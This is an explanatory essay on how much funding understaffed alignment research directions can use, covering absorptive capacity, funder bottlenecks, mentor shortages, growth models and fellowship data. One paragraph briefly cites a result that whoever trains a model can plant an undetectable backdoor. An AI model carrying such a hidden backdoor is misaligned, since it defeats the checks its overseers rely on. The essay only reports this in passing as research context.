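# How much funding an understaffed alignment research direction can use

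## What does it mean to say that a research direction cannot use more money?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. The worry is that misaligned systems might "pursue goals that no one gave them" (Open Philanthropy, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, 2025) and harm people in the process. Researchers do this work in AI companies, universities, government institutes and nonprofits, and many of the nonprofits depend on grants from a few philanthropic funders. Alignment research is part of a wider area called AI safety, which also includes security, public policy and the training of new staff.

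Some lines of alignment research receive a great deal of money and others very little. Funders may be wrong to give a line so little, or the line may have too few experienced people, clear problems or tools to do much with a larger grant. The two cases look alike from the outside, so we need some terms to tell them apart.

### Research directions

A research direction is a line of work with its own questions and methods, smaller than a field and larger than a project. In its call for proposals in technical AI safety, Open Philanthropy (2025), a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, listed 21 research areas, most of them roughly the size of a direction. Three examples show how much directions differ in what they need.

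Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, agency and rational choice are, meant to apply to any advanced AI. Typical questions are how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent, and how it should bet on a mathematical statement it has not had time to prove. The work needs hardly any equipment, but it does need people who can judge which formalisms are promising.

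Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. A researcher might record a model's internal activity on thousands of texts and find a pattern that appears whenever a certain topic comes up. They would then strengthen or suppress that pattern and check whether the output changes as predicted. This takes computing power, software and access to the model's internals. Several large AI companies have mechanistic interpretability teams.

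Cryptographic and complexity-theoretic approaches borrow from theoretical computer science, where people have long studied how a weak checker can trust the answers of a powerful and possibly dishonest prover. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate a question before a human judge. In an idealised version with perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial-time computation reaches the right answer on every problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is far larger than what such a judge could solve alone. Other results are discouraging. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs will find.

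Calling a research direction neglected means only that it has little money and few people compared with other directions. Whether it deserves more is in dispute.

### Three meanings of absorptive capacity

A limit on useful spending is usually called absorptive capacity, but the term has a different meaning in each literature that uses it.

In development economics it is the amount of investment that a country can use at an acceptable return. Hollis Chenery and Alan Strout, in a 1966 article on foreign assistance, modelled a poor country whose growth could run into a shortage of savings, a shortage of foreign currency or a "skill limit", meaning too few managers, technicians and officials to turn money into working projects. They wrote the skill limit as a ceiling on how fast investment can grow:

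I(t) ≤ (1 + β) × I(t − 1)

Here I(t) is investment in year t, and β is the highest yearly growth rate that the country's supply of skill allows. More aid does not raise this limit within the year, because the country has to train people first.

In business research, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined absorptive capacity in 1990 as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. That ability depends on what the staff already know, so a firm that starts late may not notice what it is missing. The term refers to absorbing knowledge rather than money, so a laboratory where nobody can read a complexity theory paper has low absorptive capacity, however much money it has.

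Philanthropists more often speak of "room for more funding", a phrase that the charity evaluator GiveWell made common. GiveWell asks what a charity would do with extra donations that it would not do otherwise. An excellent charity can have no room if other donors already fund everything it can carry out. Balsa Research, a small American policy nonprofit with no connection to alignment, gives an unusually direct answer in its fundraising letter, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Giving Tuesday* (2026). It wants $650,000 because that would let it grow about as fast as its staff think realistic over twelve months.

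From here on, absorptive capacity means the amount of money a direction can spend in a given period before the return on the next dollar falls below the funder's bar. This is close to the economists' sense of the term. An organisation's room for more funding is its own absorptive capacity minus the income it already expects. For example, an organisation that can use $4 million and expects $3 million has room for $1 million.

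### The bar and the period

The funding bar is the lowest expected return at which a funder will still make a grant. Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving, quoted in Mowshowitz's post, puts the bar for its global health teams at 1000 to 1, meaning that each dollar granted must produce a thousand dollars' worth of benefit in the organisation's own unit. Alignment funders tend to state their bars less precisely, and the bar can vary by direction. In its list of 21 areas, Open Philanthropy put a star on its favourites and a dagger on topics for which it would "have a high bar", and it advised applicants with a choice to avoid the topics with daggers.

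The definition can be made exact. Take everything that a direction could spend money on during a period T and rank it from best to worst. Let r(x, T) be the expected return on the x-th dollar, which falls as x grows. At a bar b, then:

absorptive capacity = the largest x for which r(x, T) ≥ b

So no direction has a single absorptive capacity. Suppose a small direction has $3 million of work this year that clears a high bar and $4 million that clears a lower one, and that, as in Chenery and Strout's model, the usable sum can grow by 20% a year as the people in the direction train others. Over five years the direction can then use about $22 million at the high bar and about $30 million at the lower one. One funder can truthfully report that the direction can use $3 million, and another that it can use $30 million. In this example most of the gap comes from the longer period and a modest part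 from the lower bar, though with a different spread of projects the lower bar could easily account for most of it.

People who argue about whether a direction is "full" often leave out both numbers. They may also disagree about r. Someone who thinks agent foundations is unlikely to matter for real AI systems will put nearly all of its projects below any reasonable bar and say that the direction cannot use more money. That is a judgement about the value of the work, and it would hold even if the direction had a hundred good researchers waiting for salaries.

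### Whose limit?

A limit on spending can sit in an organisation, in a direction, in the field as a whole or in the funder's own office.

The limit on a single organisation is the easiest to see, because it sometimes appears in the terms of a grant. In 2026, Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit for rigorous alignment research that Irving now leads. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. The funder has in effect avoided guessing in advance how much the organisation can use.

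The sum of the organisations' limits can be higher or lower than the limit of the research direction as a whole. It is too high if three groups each have room to hire the same two people, and too low if every existing group is full but a capable founder could start another. For example, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes an initial $10 million for the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety, an opportunity that existing grantees' budgets would not have shown.

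A field-wide limit is a shortage of inputs that all directions need, such as people who can run an organisation. Moving money between directions does little to relieve it, since one direction can gain these inputs only by taking them from another. Coefficient Giving claims a limit of this kind when it writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. The claim is well informed, but Coefficient Giving was recruiting when it made it.

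The limit can also be the funder's own capacity. Coefficient Giving says its staff time is the main thing that keeps it from doing more. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes a smaller case. The research nonprofit had $12 million from Open Philanthropy to regrant, but because of "limited evaluation capacity" it considered only researchers nominated by established experts. It would not have funded a researcher without a nominator, even if the direction could have used the money.

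An exchange in 2026 shows how easily people mix these limits up. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, argued on behalf of Coefficient Giving, where he works, that for want of grantmakers (staff who find, investigate and recommend grants) millions of dollars would sit in an account for another year. A commenter was puzzled. He could name five organisations, among them the evaluation group METR and the training programme MATS, that in his view could put an extra $10 million to good use. Why not simply pay them? Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a well-run group can still have a gap:

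- It may be holding out for other donors, so as not to depend on one.
- It could do some good with the money, but not enough to clear the bar.
- Its room for more funding may be new, and the funder looked at it too recently to look again.
- It may be waiting in a queue that nobody has time to work through.

Only the second of these concerns what the organisation could achieve with the money. The queue and the infrequent reviews result from limits on the funder's staff, and seeking more varied donors is the grantee's choice. An unfilled budget is therefore weak evidence that the value of the work has been misjudged, and unspent money at the funder is weak evidence that the research cannot use more.

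### Money and people in late 2026

The question has become more pressing because funding has grown much faster than the field. Most of the money that Coefficient Giving directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Forbes India's *Change agents* put the foundation's assets at about $10 billion and Moskovitz's remaining fortune at another $11 billion. In May 2026 Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures to make roughly $1 billion in AI grants that year. Coefficient Giving later reported committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and said it was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. That projection must overlap heavily with Muehlhauser's, so adding the two would count much of the money twice. In August 2026 alone Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, about as much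 as in all of 2025.

Other funding sources are nominally larger but much less certain. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) examines the charitable commitments attached to its shares. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) covers the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a fund called the Alignment Project with a coalition of companies, foundations and other governments.

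| Source | Sum | Purpose | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | over $1 billion in 2026 | AI safety, security, fieldbuilding | now, some of it over several years |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | alignment research | first 60 grantees chosen |
| OpenAI Foundation | at least $1 billion in 2026 | health, jobs, communities, AI resilience | now |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | about $74 billion in shares | not yet settled | no timetable |
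| Anthropic employees' pledges and company match | about $70 billion in shares | donors' choice | mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion at the listing price | undecided | not binding; sales restricted for up to a year |

The Anthropic rows cover every cause a donor might pick, from food banks to malaria, and their value moves with the share price. If donors gave 5% of the fund, the employees' pledges and the match to alignment research over ten years, that would be about $720 million a year, less than Coefficient Giving alone now commits to AI safety. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that, before the listing, Coefficient Giving's chief executive Alexander Berger projected about $40 billion a year of new American philanthropy from AI wealth, again for all causes. A fall in AI valuations would shrink most of this at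 once. Chen (2026) lists that risk first in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* and suspects that even the older funders have much of their wealth tied to AI.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the best available count of people in the field, estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post extrapolated the trend to about 1,400 people by May 2026. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that this was probably too low because the original count had missed staff at AI companies and some academics.

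Dividing $1 billion by 1,400 people gives around $700,000 each, which would be an unusually large budget in most sciences. This figure is only a rough signal, because many of those people draw salaries from companies or governments and need no grant, some of the money buys computing time, and some grants run for two or three years. Growth rates are better evidence. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments have risen about sixfold in two years, whereas the technical workforce took three years to double. Even if the count is off by half, funding has grown much faster than the workforce.

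## Why can extra money fail to produce extra research?

A research direction mainly needs experienced people, less experienced people, computing power and good problems. Extra money achieves little when it buys more of one input while the work is short of another, which is called the binding constraint. In the model below, the binding constraint is mentors, meaning researchers experienced enough to choose problems and supervise others. Most of the arithmetic applies to any input that money cannot buy quickly.

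### Inputs that need each other

Suppose that junior researchers do useful work only under supervision, and that each mentor can supervise only so many of them before quality falls. That number is the mentor's supervision span. Then:

supervised juniors = min(budget for juniors ÷ cost of a junior, supervision span × mentors)

Here "min" means the smaller of the number of juniors the direction can pay and the number it can supervise.

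Suppose a hypothetical direction has 6 mentors, who cost $250,000 a year each and can each supervise 3 juniors at $150,000 a year. The direction can use $1.5 million a year for mentors and $2.7 million for 18 juniors, or $4.2 million in total. Every extra $150,000 puts another junior to work until funding reaches that total, after which more money adds no supervised research.

Now a funder offers $20 million for one year, which is only about 2% of what Good Ventures expected to grant for AI in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The direction has no research use for $15.8 million of that. It could leave the money in the bank, raise everyone's pay, or hire about 105 more juniors, which would leave each mentor supervising about twenty people. The direction could use the full $20 million if it were spread over a little under five years, even if it stayed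 at six mentors.

The span of 3 is made up, but MATS did hear in 23 interviews in late 2025 that quality drops when a senior researcher takes on more than a few juniors.

### When money can replace part of a mentor

The formula above is too strict, because mentors spend part of their time on tasks that someone else could do. Suppose an assistant costing $120,000 takes over a mentor's paperwork, hiring and routine code review, so the mentor can supervise four juniors instead of three. Six assistants then make room for six more juniors. The assistants and juniors together cost $1.62 million, or $270,000 per added junior instead of $150,000. A funder who will pay at most $200,000 for an additional supervised junior should stop at $4.2 million, while one who will pay $300,000 can spend up to $5.82 million.

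Economists have a standard formula for inputs that can partly replace each other. Let m be the quantity of mentors and x the quantity of everything else, and set both to 1 at today's level. If the two matter equally at today's mix, then:

output = (½m^ρ + ½x^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. At σ = 0, neither input can replace the other, and the formula becomes the strict "min" rule. At σ = 1, it becomes √(mx). The table shows what happens if the number of mentors stays fixed while the amount of everything else quadruples.

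| σ | Output compared with today | Return on the next dollar compared with today | How far other inputs can grow before that return halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | zero | not at all |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 16% | to 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2.0 times | 50% | to 4 times |
| 2 | 2.25 times | 75% | it never quite halves |

If money can replace some of a mentor's work, the return on extra funding falls gradually instead of dropping to zero at a particular sum. But when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1, the number of mentors still limits output. At σ = 0.5, no budget can double today's output without more mentors.

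Nobody seems to have estimated σ for any direction in alignment research. It is probably higher in mechanistic interpretability than in agent foundations, where there is little to buy except people's time. Funders who disagree about whether a direction can grow may simply be guessing different values of σ.

### How quickly the limit can rise

Most new mentors are former juniors. Suppose that in the invented direction, juniors are supervised for three years, one in five then becomes a mentor, and 5% of mentors leave each year. Juniors who finish make room for new ones, and there is always enough money to fill the places.

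If the 18 juniors are spread evenly over the three years, six finish in the first year. On average 1.2 of them become mentors and 0.3 of a mentor leaves, so the number of mentors rises by 0.9, or 15%. Growth then settles at a slightly lower rate. A growing direction has more juniors in their first year than in their third, so fewer than a third of them finish in any one year. Let g be the steady growth rate, p the share of juniors who become mentors, k the span and d the share of mentors who leave. Then:

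1 + g = (1 − d) + p × k ÷ [1 + (1 + g) + (1 + g)²]

With p = 0.2, k = 3 and d = 0.05, g comes to about 13% a year. This is the ceiling on growth in Chenery and Strout's formula, β, worked out from its causes. Changing one number at a time gives the following:

| Change | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| none | 13% | just under 6 years |
| two in five juniors become mentors | 26% | 3 years |
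| span of 4 instead of 3 | 17–18% | 4.3 years |
| no mentor ever leaves | 17% | 4.4 years |
| 15% of mentors leave each year | 4% | 17 years |

A mentor and three juniors together cost $700,000 a year, so the direction would need 29 mentors to use $20 million every year. It would have that many in about thirteen years at the original rate, or in a little under seven if two in five juniors became mentors.

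That second figure depends on how the share doubles. Better training might double it. But a direction can also reach two in five by promoting people who are not ready. The staff list would then show the same growth in mentors as it would with better training, but each mentor would supervise fewer people or supervise them less well.

Recruiting mentors from outside is faster than training them. If the direction persuades three established researchers to join as mentors, it gains nine places at once, and the funding it can use rises from $4.2 million to $6.3 million a year. Training three more mentors of its own would take more than three years.

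*Industrializing a small field* (2026) argues that funders mostly wait for applications, and urges them to work out what is missing, find people in neighbouring subjects and offer whole research groups money to change focus. For example, Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell devised a cryptographic framework that AI verification researchers have since adopted, but the post reports no public sign that any AI safety funder had offered them money to do more. This is weak evidence that nobody asked, because funders do not publish most of their approaches to researchers. The post also acknowledges that the UK's Alignment Project already funds several cryptographers.

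If the three new mentors come from another alignment direction, of course, that direction loses nine places.

### Penrose's limit on the growth of firms

The economist Edith Penrose described much the same mechanism in companies in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). Her understanding of companies came partly from a summer she spent inside the Hercules Powder Company, an American chemical manufacturer, in 1954 (Langlois, *Edith Penrose*, 2024).

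Penrose observed that the members of a management team have experience of working together in a particular firm, which no firm can hire on the open market. Newcomers have to acquire it on the job, with help from the managers already there. Mahoney (2009), summarising Penrose's 1959 book in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*, writes that the existing managers' time is needed "even to greet, let alone to install and instruct, the new personnel". The current managers therefore limit how many new ones the firm can absorb in a given period. If the firm expands faster, its efficiency suffers. Economists later named this the Penrose effect.

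Managers' time limits how fast a firm can grow, not how large it can become. Once the newcomers have settled in and the plans for one expansion are complete, the managers have time to spare for the next one. For the same reason, a research direction that can't use more money this year may be able to next year.

Penrose's argument also reduces the gain of nine places. An outside professor may know how to supervise but not yet know which problems in the direction are dead ends. If each of the three recruits takes up enough of the existing mentors' time in the first year to eliminate one junior place, the gain that year is six places.

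New organisations have a similar problem. *The Penrose Effect and Emerging Technologies* starts from Penrose's point that nobody can set up a new branch from job descriptions alone, and that some of its staff should be experienced people who pass on what they know. By this argument, experienced staff should matter most where a technology is new and has a steep learning curve. The paper's test case is the Imperial German Air Service, which doubled in size at the end of the First World War. In the invented direction, moving two of the six mentors to a new institute would help the institute, but the total number of supervised places would still be 18.

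Unlike a firm, a research direction can grow when outsiders start separate groups. These people need to learn the subject but not an existing organisation's habits, so Penrose's limit should restrict a direction's growth less than that of any single organisation within it.

Some people in AI safety don't accept that fast growth is risky. *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) argues that even if outreach attracts many weak candidates, funders and advanced training programmes can keep their standards high, and that funders can slow growth later by cutting grants. Most talented people are still outside the field, so growth might raise the average level of talent. This is a fair answer to the worry about who gets in, but a weaker one to Penrose, because strict selection also takes up experienced people's time and those who pass still need supervision.

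### Growth in six scientific fields

Real fields also show a delay between hearing of an idea and working on it. *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) uses a model from epidemiology. In the model, people susceptible to an idea come into contact with someone who uses it, spend some time as apprentices, then publish on the subject and can pass the idea on, and eventually stop. The paper fits this model to the numbers of authors in cosmological inflation, cosmic strings, prions, H5N1 influenza, carbon nanotubes and quantum computing.

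The apprenticeships lasted an estimated 1.4 to 5 years, so the three years in the invented example are not unusual. Each active author passed the idea on to between about 2 and 64 others. The figure in the example is roughly four, since a mentor stays for twenty years on average and trains a new mentor every five. The comparison favors the real fields, because publishing one paper on a subject is much easier than supervising other people in it.

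Contact was most effective in the two purely theoretical fields, inflation and cosmic strings, and least effective in the mainly experimental ones, prions and nanotubes. Bettencourt and colleagues think this is because pencil-and-paper techniques are easier to teach than the ability to build and run a laboratory. By that reasoning, agent foundations could grow faster than interpretability, but only if its techniques are settled enough to teach.

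Carbon nanotube research had an unusual start because about 500 scientists were already working on similar forms of carbon and were nearly ready to contribute, so the field did not have to train its first recruits from scratch. A small alignment direction with a large neighbouring discipline may be in a similar position. Relying too much on compound growth is risky, though, because the number of authors in cosmic inflation research rose in nearly a straight line for over twenty years.

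The model fits all six fields well, but it has many adjustable numbers and the curves are smooth. The good fit is therefore only modest evidence that apprenticeship held these fields back.

### Higher pay instead of more people

Money can also disappear into prices. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, starts from an identity. If people are the only input, then:

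E = N × w

Spending on research equals the number of researchers times their average pay. If the number of researchers cannot change, doubling spending doubles their pay and produces no additional research. A single employer may not notice this, because it can always hire by outbidding another employer, but that doesn't increase the total number of researchers.

In practice higher pay attracts some people. The elasticity of labour supply, ε, is the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1%. If it is constant, spending that grows by a factor of F has these effects:

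staff grow by a factor of F^(ε/(1 + ε))

pay grows by a factor of F^(1/(1 + ε))

If the elasticity of researcher supply with respect to pay (ε) is 0.5, doubling spending raises staff by 26% and pay by 59%. At ε = 1, staff and pay each rise by 41%. At ε = 2, staff rises by 59% and pay by 26%. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that a significant share of extra American government research money went into higher pay.

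A direction hires juniors and mentors in different labour markets. It employs only a tiny share of all programmers and mathematicians, so it can probably hire more juniors without raising their pay much. Nobody can replace its few mentors this year, so their ε is close to zero. If the six mentors in the example split the part of the $20 million that the juniors did not need, each would earn about $2.9 million.

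Some of that could still be useful, because AI companies can hire mentors away. In the earlier table, the doubling time is six years if 5% of mentors leave each year and seventeen years if 15% do, so a raise that keeps mentors from leaving is worth a lot. But a raise for someone who would have stayed anyway gives them more money without producing extra research.

One reply to Romer's argument is that research also needs equipment, which suppliers can provide in large quantities. Romer answers that equipment was only 5 to 7% of research spending in American universities at the time, and that a government that wants more equipment should subsidise it directly. The first point is weaker for alignment research that runs large models, where computing can be a major cost. But if a direction is short of computing power, a grant for computing power is still better than a general one.

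Another reply is that a subsidy can move scientists to more valuable projects even if it creates no new scientists. Romer doubts that governments can choose those projects well enough. For a philanthropic funder, however, moving people to more valuable work is the main purpose of a grant. If a grant moves a good engineer from advertising software to alignment, alignment research gains an engineer even though the economy as a whole does not. The pay effect is a serious objection only when the grant moves people between alignment projects of similar value.

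The last reply is that the supply of researchers responds to funding in the long run. Romer's figures suggest that it responds faster when people can come from elsewhere. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of US citizens earning American science and engineering doctorates each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number of noncitizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000.

### Why a large grant can work where a small one fails

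Unlike in the cases so far, at small scale a later dollar can be more useful than the first, because some costs come all at once. Penrose noted that firms can usually get resources only in whole units, even when they need just part of one. A research group may be unable to hire an operations manager half-time or lease a third of a computing cluster.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an interpretability group needs $1.2 million for software, engineers and administration before anyone can run an experiment, and $300,000 for each researcher after that. A $1 million grant produces no research. A $3 million grant supports 6 researchers and a $6 million grant supports 16, so doubling the grant multiplies the number of researchers by about 2.7.

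A funder can calculate absorptive capacity by ranking dollars from best to worst only if each dollar can be judged separately. When the first million is worthless without the second, the funder has to compare the whole grant with its funding bar. The failure of a $300,000 pilot grant is then very weak evidence about what $3 million would do. But anyone whose project has failed can claim the grant was too small, so applicants should have to state in advance how much they need and explain what the fixed costs are.

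Working alongside others can have a similar effect. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, modelled a group's output as the sum of what its members do alone and what each pair gains from talking to each other:

output = aN + b × N(N − 1) ÷ 2

In a group of N people, a new member adds a + bN, where a is the average individual contribution and b is the average value of a link between two people. Each newcomer therefore adds more than the one before. At some size, people can no longer keep up with all their colleagues, so the group splits into subgroups and most of the extra gain stops.

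They tested this against Britain's 2008 assessment of university research, in which expert panels graded each department's work. Average quality rose with group size up to a point, then mostly levelled off. They defined half that size as the critical mass, below which a group is vulnerable in the long term. The critical mass was 2 people or fewer in pure mathematics, about 6 in applied mathematics and about 13 in physics. Computer science had three values, 6, 16 and 25, perhaps because the subject contains several kinds of work. New staff added most to medium-sized groups, those between one and two times the critical mass.

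One guess is that agent foundations resembles pure mathematics and interpretability is more like physics. If so, a funder can support agent foundations researchers two at a time and lose little, but a dozen grants to isolated interpretability researchers could achieve much less than one group of twelve.

The evidence for critical mass is mixed. Good departments attract staff, so they may be large because they are good. Kenna and Berche reject this as the main explanation because quality would then keep rising with size, without the break they found in most subjects. But university budgets and teaching needs could also produce a break. A follow-up from the same line of research, *Academic research groups* (2015), reports that multiple citation analyses found no threshold below which research becomes poor. It is safer to expect research to improve gradually as a group grows than to expect a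 sharp drop in quality below six or thirteen people.

Whole fields show rising returns only some of the time. Bettencourt and colleagues compared the number of new papers each year with the number of new authors in the six fields above. Returns rose in the theoretical and technological fields and fell in the two biomedical ones. When the number of new authors doubled, the number of new papers multiplied by about 2.4 in cosmological inflation but only 1.7 in prion research. In quantum computing, papers and authors grew in proportion until the mid-1990s, when new algorithms and experiments opened up the subject. After that, papers grew faster than authors. These counts don't measure the quality of the papers. The researchers also suspect that heavy funding explains part of the rise in nanotechnology and quantum computing.

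A research direction can have too little money to cover its fixed costs and, at higher spending, too few mentors to supervise new researchers. The range of grant sizes that work well between these limits may be narrow.

### What the mentor model leaves out

In the model, juniors who do not become mentors leave after three years. Many would stay on as independent researchers who need a salary but no supervision, so the model understates capacity in this respect. If half of these juniors stayed in the invented direction, at $200,000 each, there would be about seven of them after three years. They would add $1.4 million to the roughly $6 million a year that the direction could use by then.

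An estimate of capacity that ignores the mentors' own research will be too high. Say a mentor working alone produces as much as four juniors, and each junior takes up 15% of the mentor's time. If one junior's output is one unit, three juniors add three units but reduce the mentor's output by 1.8, for a net gain of 1.2. The juniors may still be worth funding because some will become mentors, but a mentor who declines to supervise anyone is not necessarily being selfish.

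Mentors also differ far more than the model allows. If one of the six has most of the good ideas, losing that person would reduce research output by much more than the loss of three places suggests, and a direction with 29 mentors may not produce five times as much research as one with six.

Finally, the model assumes that every supervised junior has a worthwhile problem to work on. If the direction has only ten such problems, each big enough for one person, it can use at most ten juniors, even if it recruits three more mentors.

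## How does a shortage of mentors limit growth?

In the growth model, each mentor can supervise a fixed number of people. Money can pay for those people, but it does little to replace their mentor's work.

### What a mentor adds to a salary

Suppose a new interpretability researcher has a salary, enough computing power and a plan to find the pattern of internal activity that occurs when a model lies. After four months, they find a pattern that appears whenever the model gives a false answer. It also appears when the model summarises a novel about a con man, so it probably tracks the subject of lying rather than whether the model is honest. A mentor who had made that mistake before would have suggested a test like this in the first week. At a salary of $150,000 a year, the delay costs $50,000, and it costs more if the researcher publishes without noticing the mistake and other people build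 on the result.

Help with choosing the problem may matter even more. Researchers often end papers with a list of open questions, but they rarely publish their failures, so a newcomer can't tell which of those questions they have already tried and dropped. People in the field call the ability to choose well "research taste". MATS Research says it includes spotting promising directions, keeping projects to a sensible size and setting priorities without constant guidance, and suggests that it is both the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate.

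Mentors also vouch for people to employers. The employers MATS interviewed put more trust in a recommendation from a researcher whose standards they knew than in degrees, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Someone who has studied alone for a year on a grant may have learned as much as someone with a mentor, but has nobody who can confirm it.

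### Why employers with money turn juniors away

The 2026 MATS study describes how this shortage makes employers very selective. John Teichman conducted its 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders from companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. He heard that even organisations with funding could not take on many juniors, because they had too few senior people to supervise them. They wanted recruits who needed almost no supervision, usually experienced researchers who could set their own agenda. But people mostly get that experience in junior jobs, which these employers could offer few of.

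Each employer has good reason not to train juniors. Training takes up a mentor's time now, and a richer employer may hire the junior away just as they start to become productive. But if every organisation waits for others to do the training, the field ends up with fewer experienced people than any of them would like.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview from early 2026, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd gives much the same account. Hiring managers tell him they have the money and a clear need, but candidates fall below their bar. He also says that some managers at OpenAI have 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that one on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Teams this large are consistent with the idea that a mentor can handle only a few juniors, because a manager with 18 reports can't give any of them much help, so most of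 them have to be able to work independently. Kidd says this is why such teams want recruits who can soon lead others.

He reports that Anthropic's alignment science team is tripling in size each year and that FAR.AI is doubling, while the field as a whole grows by about 25%. Some of the growth in the fastest-growing teams therefore probably leaves other teams in the field with fewer people.

Teichman's MATS study reports impressions without counts, so readers can't tell whether five interviewees or twenty complained about supervision. MATS chose the organisations, and he spoke to employers and funders but not to the applicants they rejected. MATS also raises money to train researchers, which gives it a reason to find that employers want better-trained ones. But the finding that junior researchers are plentiful and senior ones scarce is awkward for a programme whose graduates are mostly junior,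 which makes it a little more believable.

Teichman also found an exception at some of the larger organisations, where internal headcount limits had stopped teams from growing when they clearly had room. More mentors would not have helped those teams grow.

An earlier MATS study, from May 2024, drew on interviews with 31 lab leads and hiring managers. It sorted researchers into "connectors", who start new lines of research by linking theory to experiment, "iterators", who develop existing lines, and "amplifiers", who manage and support other people. Most employers wanted iterators, and hardly any were hiring connectors. According to Kidd, organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers most, because few people are good at both research and management, so the shortage of supervisors was already visible.

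By late 2025 employers still mainly wanted iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, partly because AI systems will do more of the routine work. Teichman told a reader that nobody at MATS had formally checked how well the 2024 predictions had held up. The two studies also used different interviewees, so the change in opinion may be smaller than it looks.

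### How many people the fellowships train

Newcomers usually meet their first mentor in a fellowship, a programme of a few months in which they carry out a project under an established researcher. *Where do AI safety fellows go* traces 647 alumni of nine such programmes. The largest seven are:

| Fellowship | Alumni in the data | Share who did another fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 21% |
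| GovAI | 118 | 20% |
| ERA | 84 | 30% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 25% |
| Talos | 62 | 32% |
| Apart | 52 | 21% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 26% |

GovAI and Talos mainly prepare people for policy work. The data cover fewer than half of all MATS alumni, who numbered 446 by early 2026, according to Kidd.

MATS accepts about 7% of the people who apply to work with particular mentors. Three quarters of its fellows stay on after the first three months, usually for another six and sometimes for twelve. Kidd says 80% of alumni have gone on to permanent work in AI safety, though he includes some independent researchers who live on grants. A programme this selective picks many people who would have done well anyway, so the 80% figure does not show how much the training helped.

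Kidd recalls an acceptance rate of about 2% for Anthropic's own fellowship, which roughly fits one successful applicant's announcement of 32 places for more than 2,000 applications. BusinessToday's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* says the fellowship lasts four months and provides $3,850 a week in the United States, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. That comes to roughly $125,000 per fellow. A company that can offer this much is probably not turning people away for lack of money. Computing power does not seem to be the limit at MATS either, since each fellow can request up to $12,000 worth and most use far less.

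Low acceptance rates are weaker evidence of wasted talent than they look, because the same people apply to several programmes. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to five fellowships with 50 places each. Every fellowship accepts 5%, but if nobody gets two offers, 25% get in somewhere. Weak applicants may also reapply every few months, while strong ones stop once they have a place. But mentors have said publicly that they turn down very good people, which repeated applications by weak candidates would not explain.

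Selection takes a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes spending 22 hours on a single MATS application, 13 of them on questions for particular mentors, without getting an offer. At a 7% acceptance rate, there are about 14 applicants for each place. If they spend half as long on average, filling one place takes more than 150 hours of applicants' time, plus the time needed to review their applications.

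People who run training programmes expected about 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. That is more than the whole field, which has roughly 1,400 people according to the extrapolation quoted earlier. At 25% annual growth, a field that size adds about 350 jobs a year. If 80% of 2,000 fellows found work in the field, as 80% of MATS alumni did, it would more than double in a year. The comparison is rough, because the workforce count is probably too low, some fellows are students who are not yet looking for work, and about one in eight of the alumni in the table's data had already done another fellowship. But most of the 2026 fellows can't find work in the field, as most MATS alumni did, unless hiring speeds up a great deal.

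The fellowships can take so many people because each person stays only three months. Two thousand fellowships of that length require 500 years of supervision, which about 170 mentors could provide in a year if each supervised three fellows at a time. If all 2,000 fellows then needed three years of supervision, as in the growth model, and another 2,000 arrived each year, the field would soon have 6,000 juniors and need 2,000 mentors. The shortage therefore matters most after the fellowship, when people look for a first job. Employers told Teichman that three months is often too short to show who can work independently and who does well only under close supervision.

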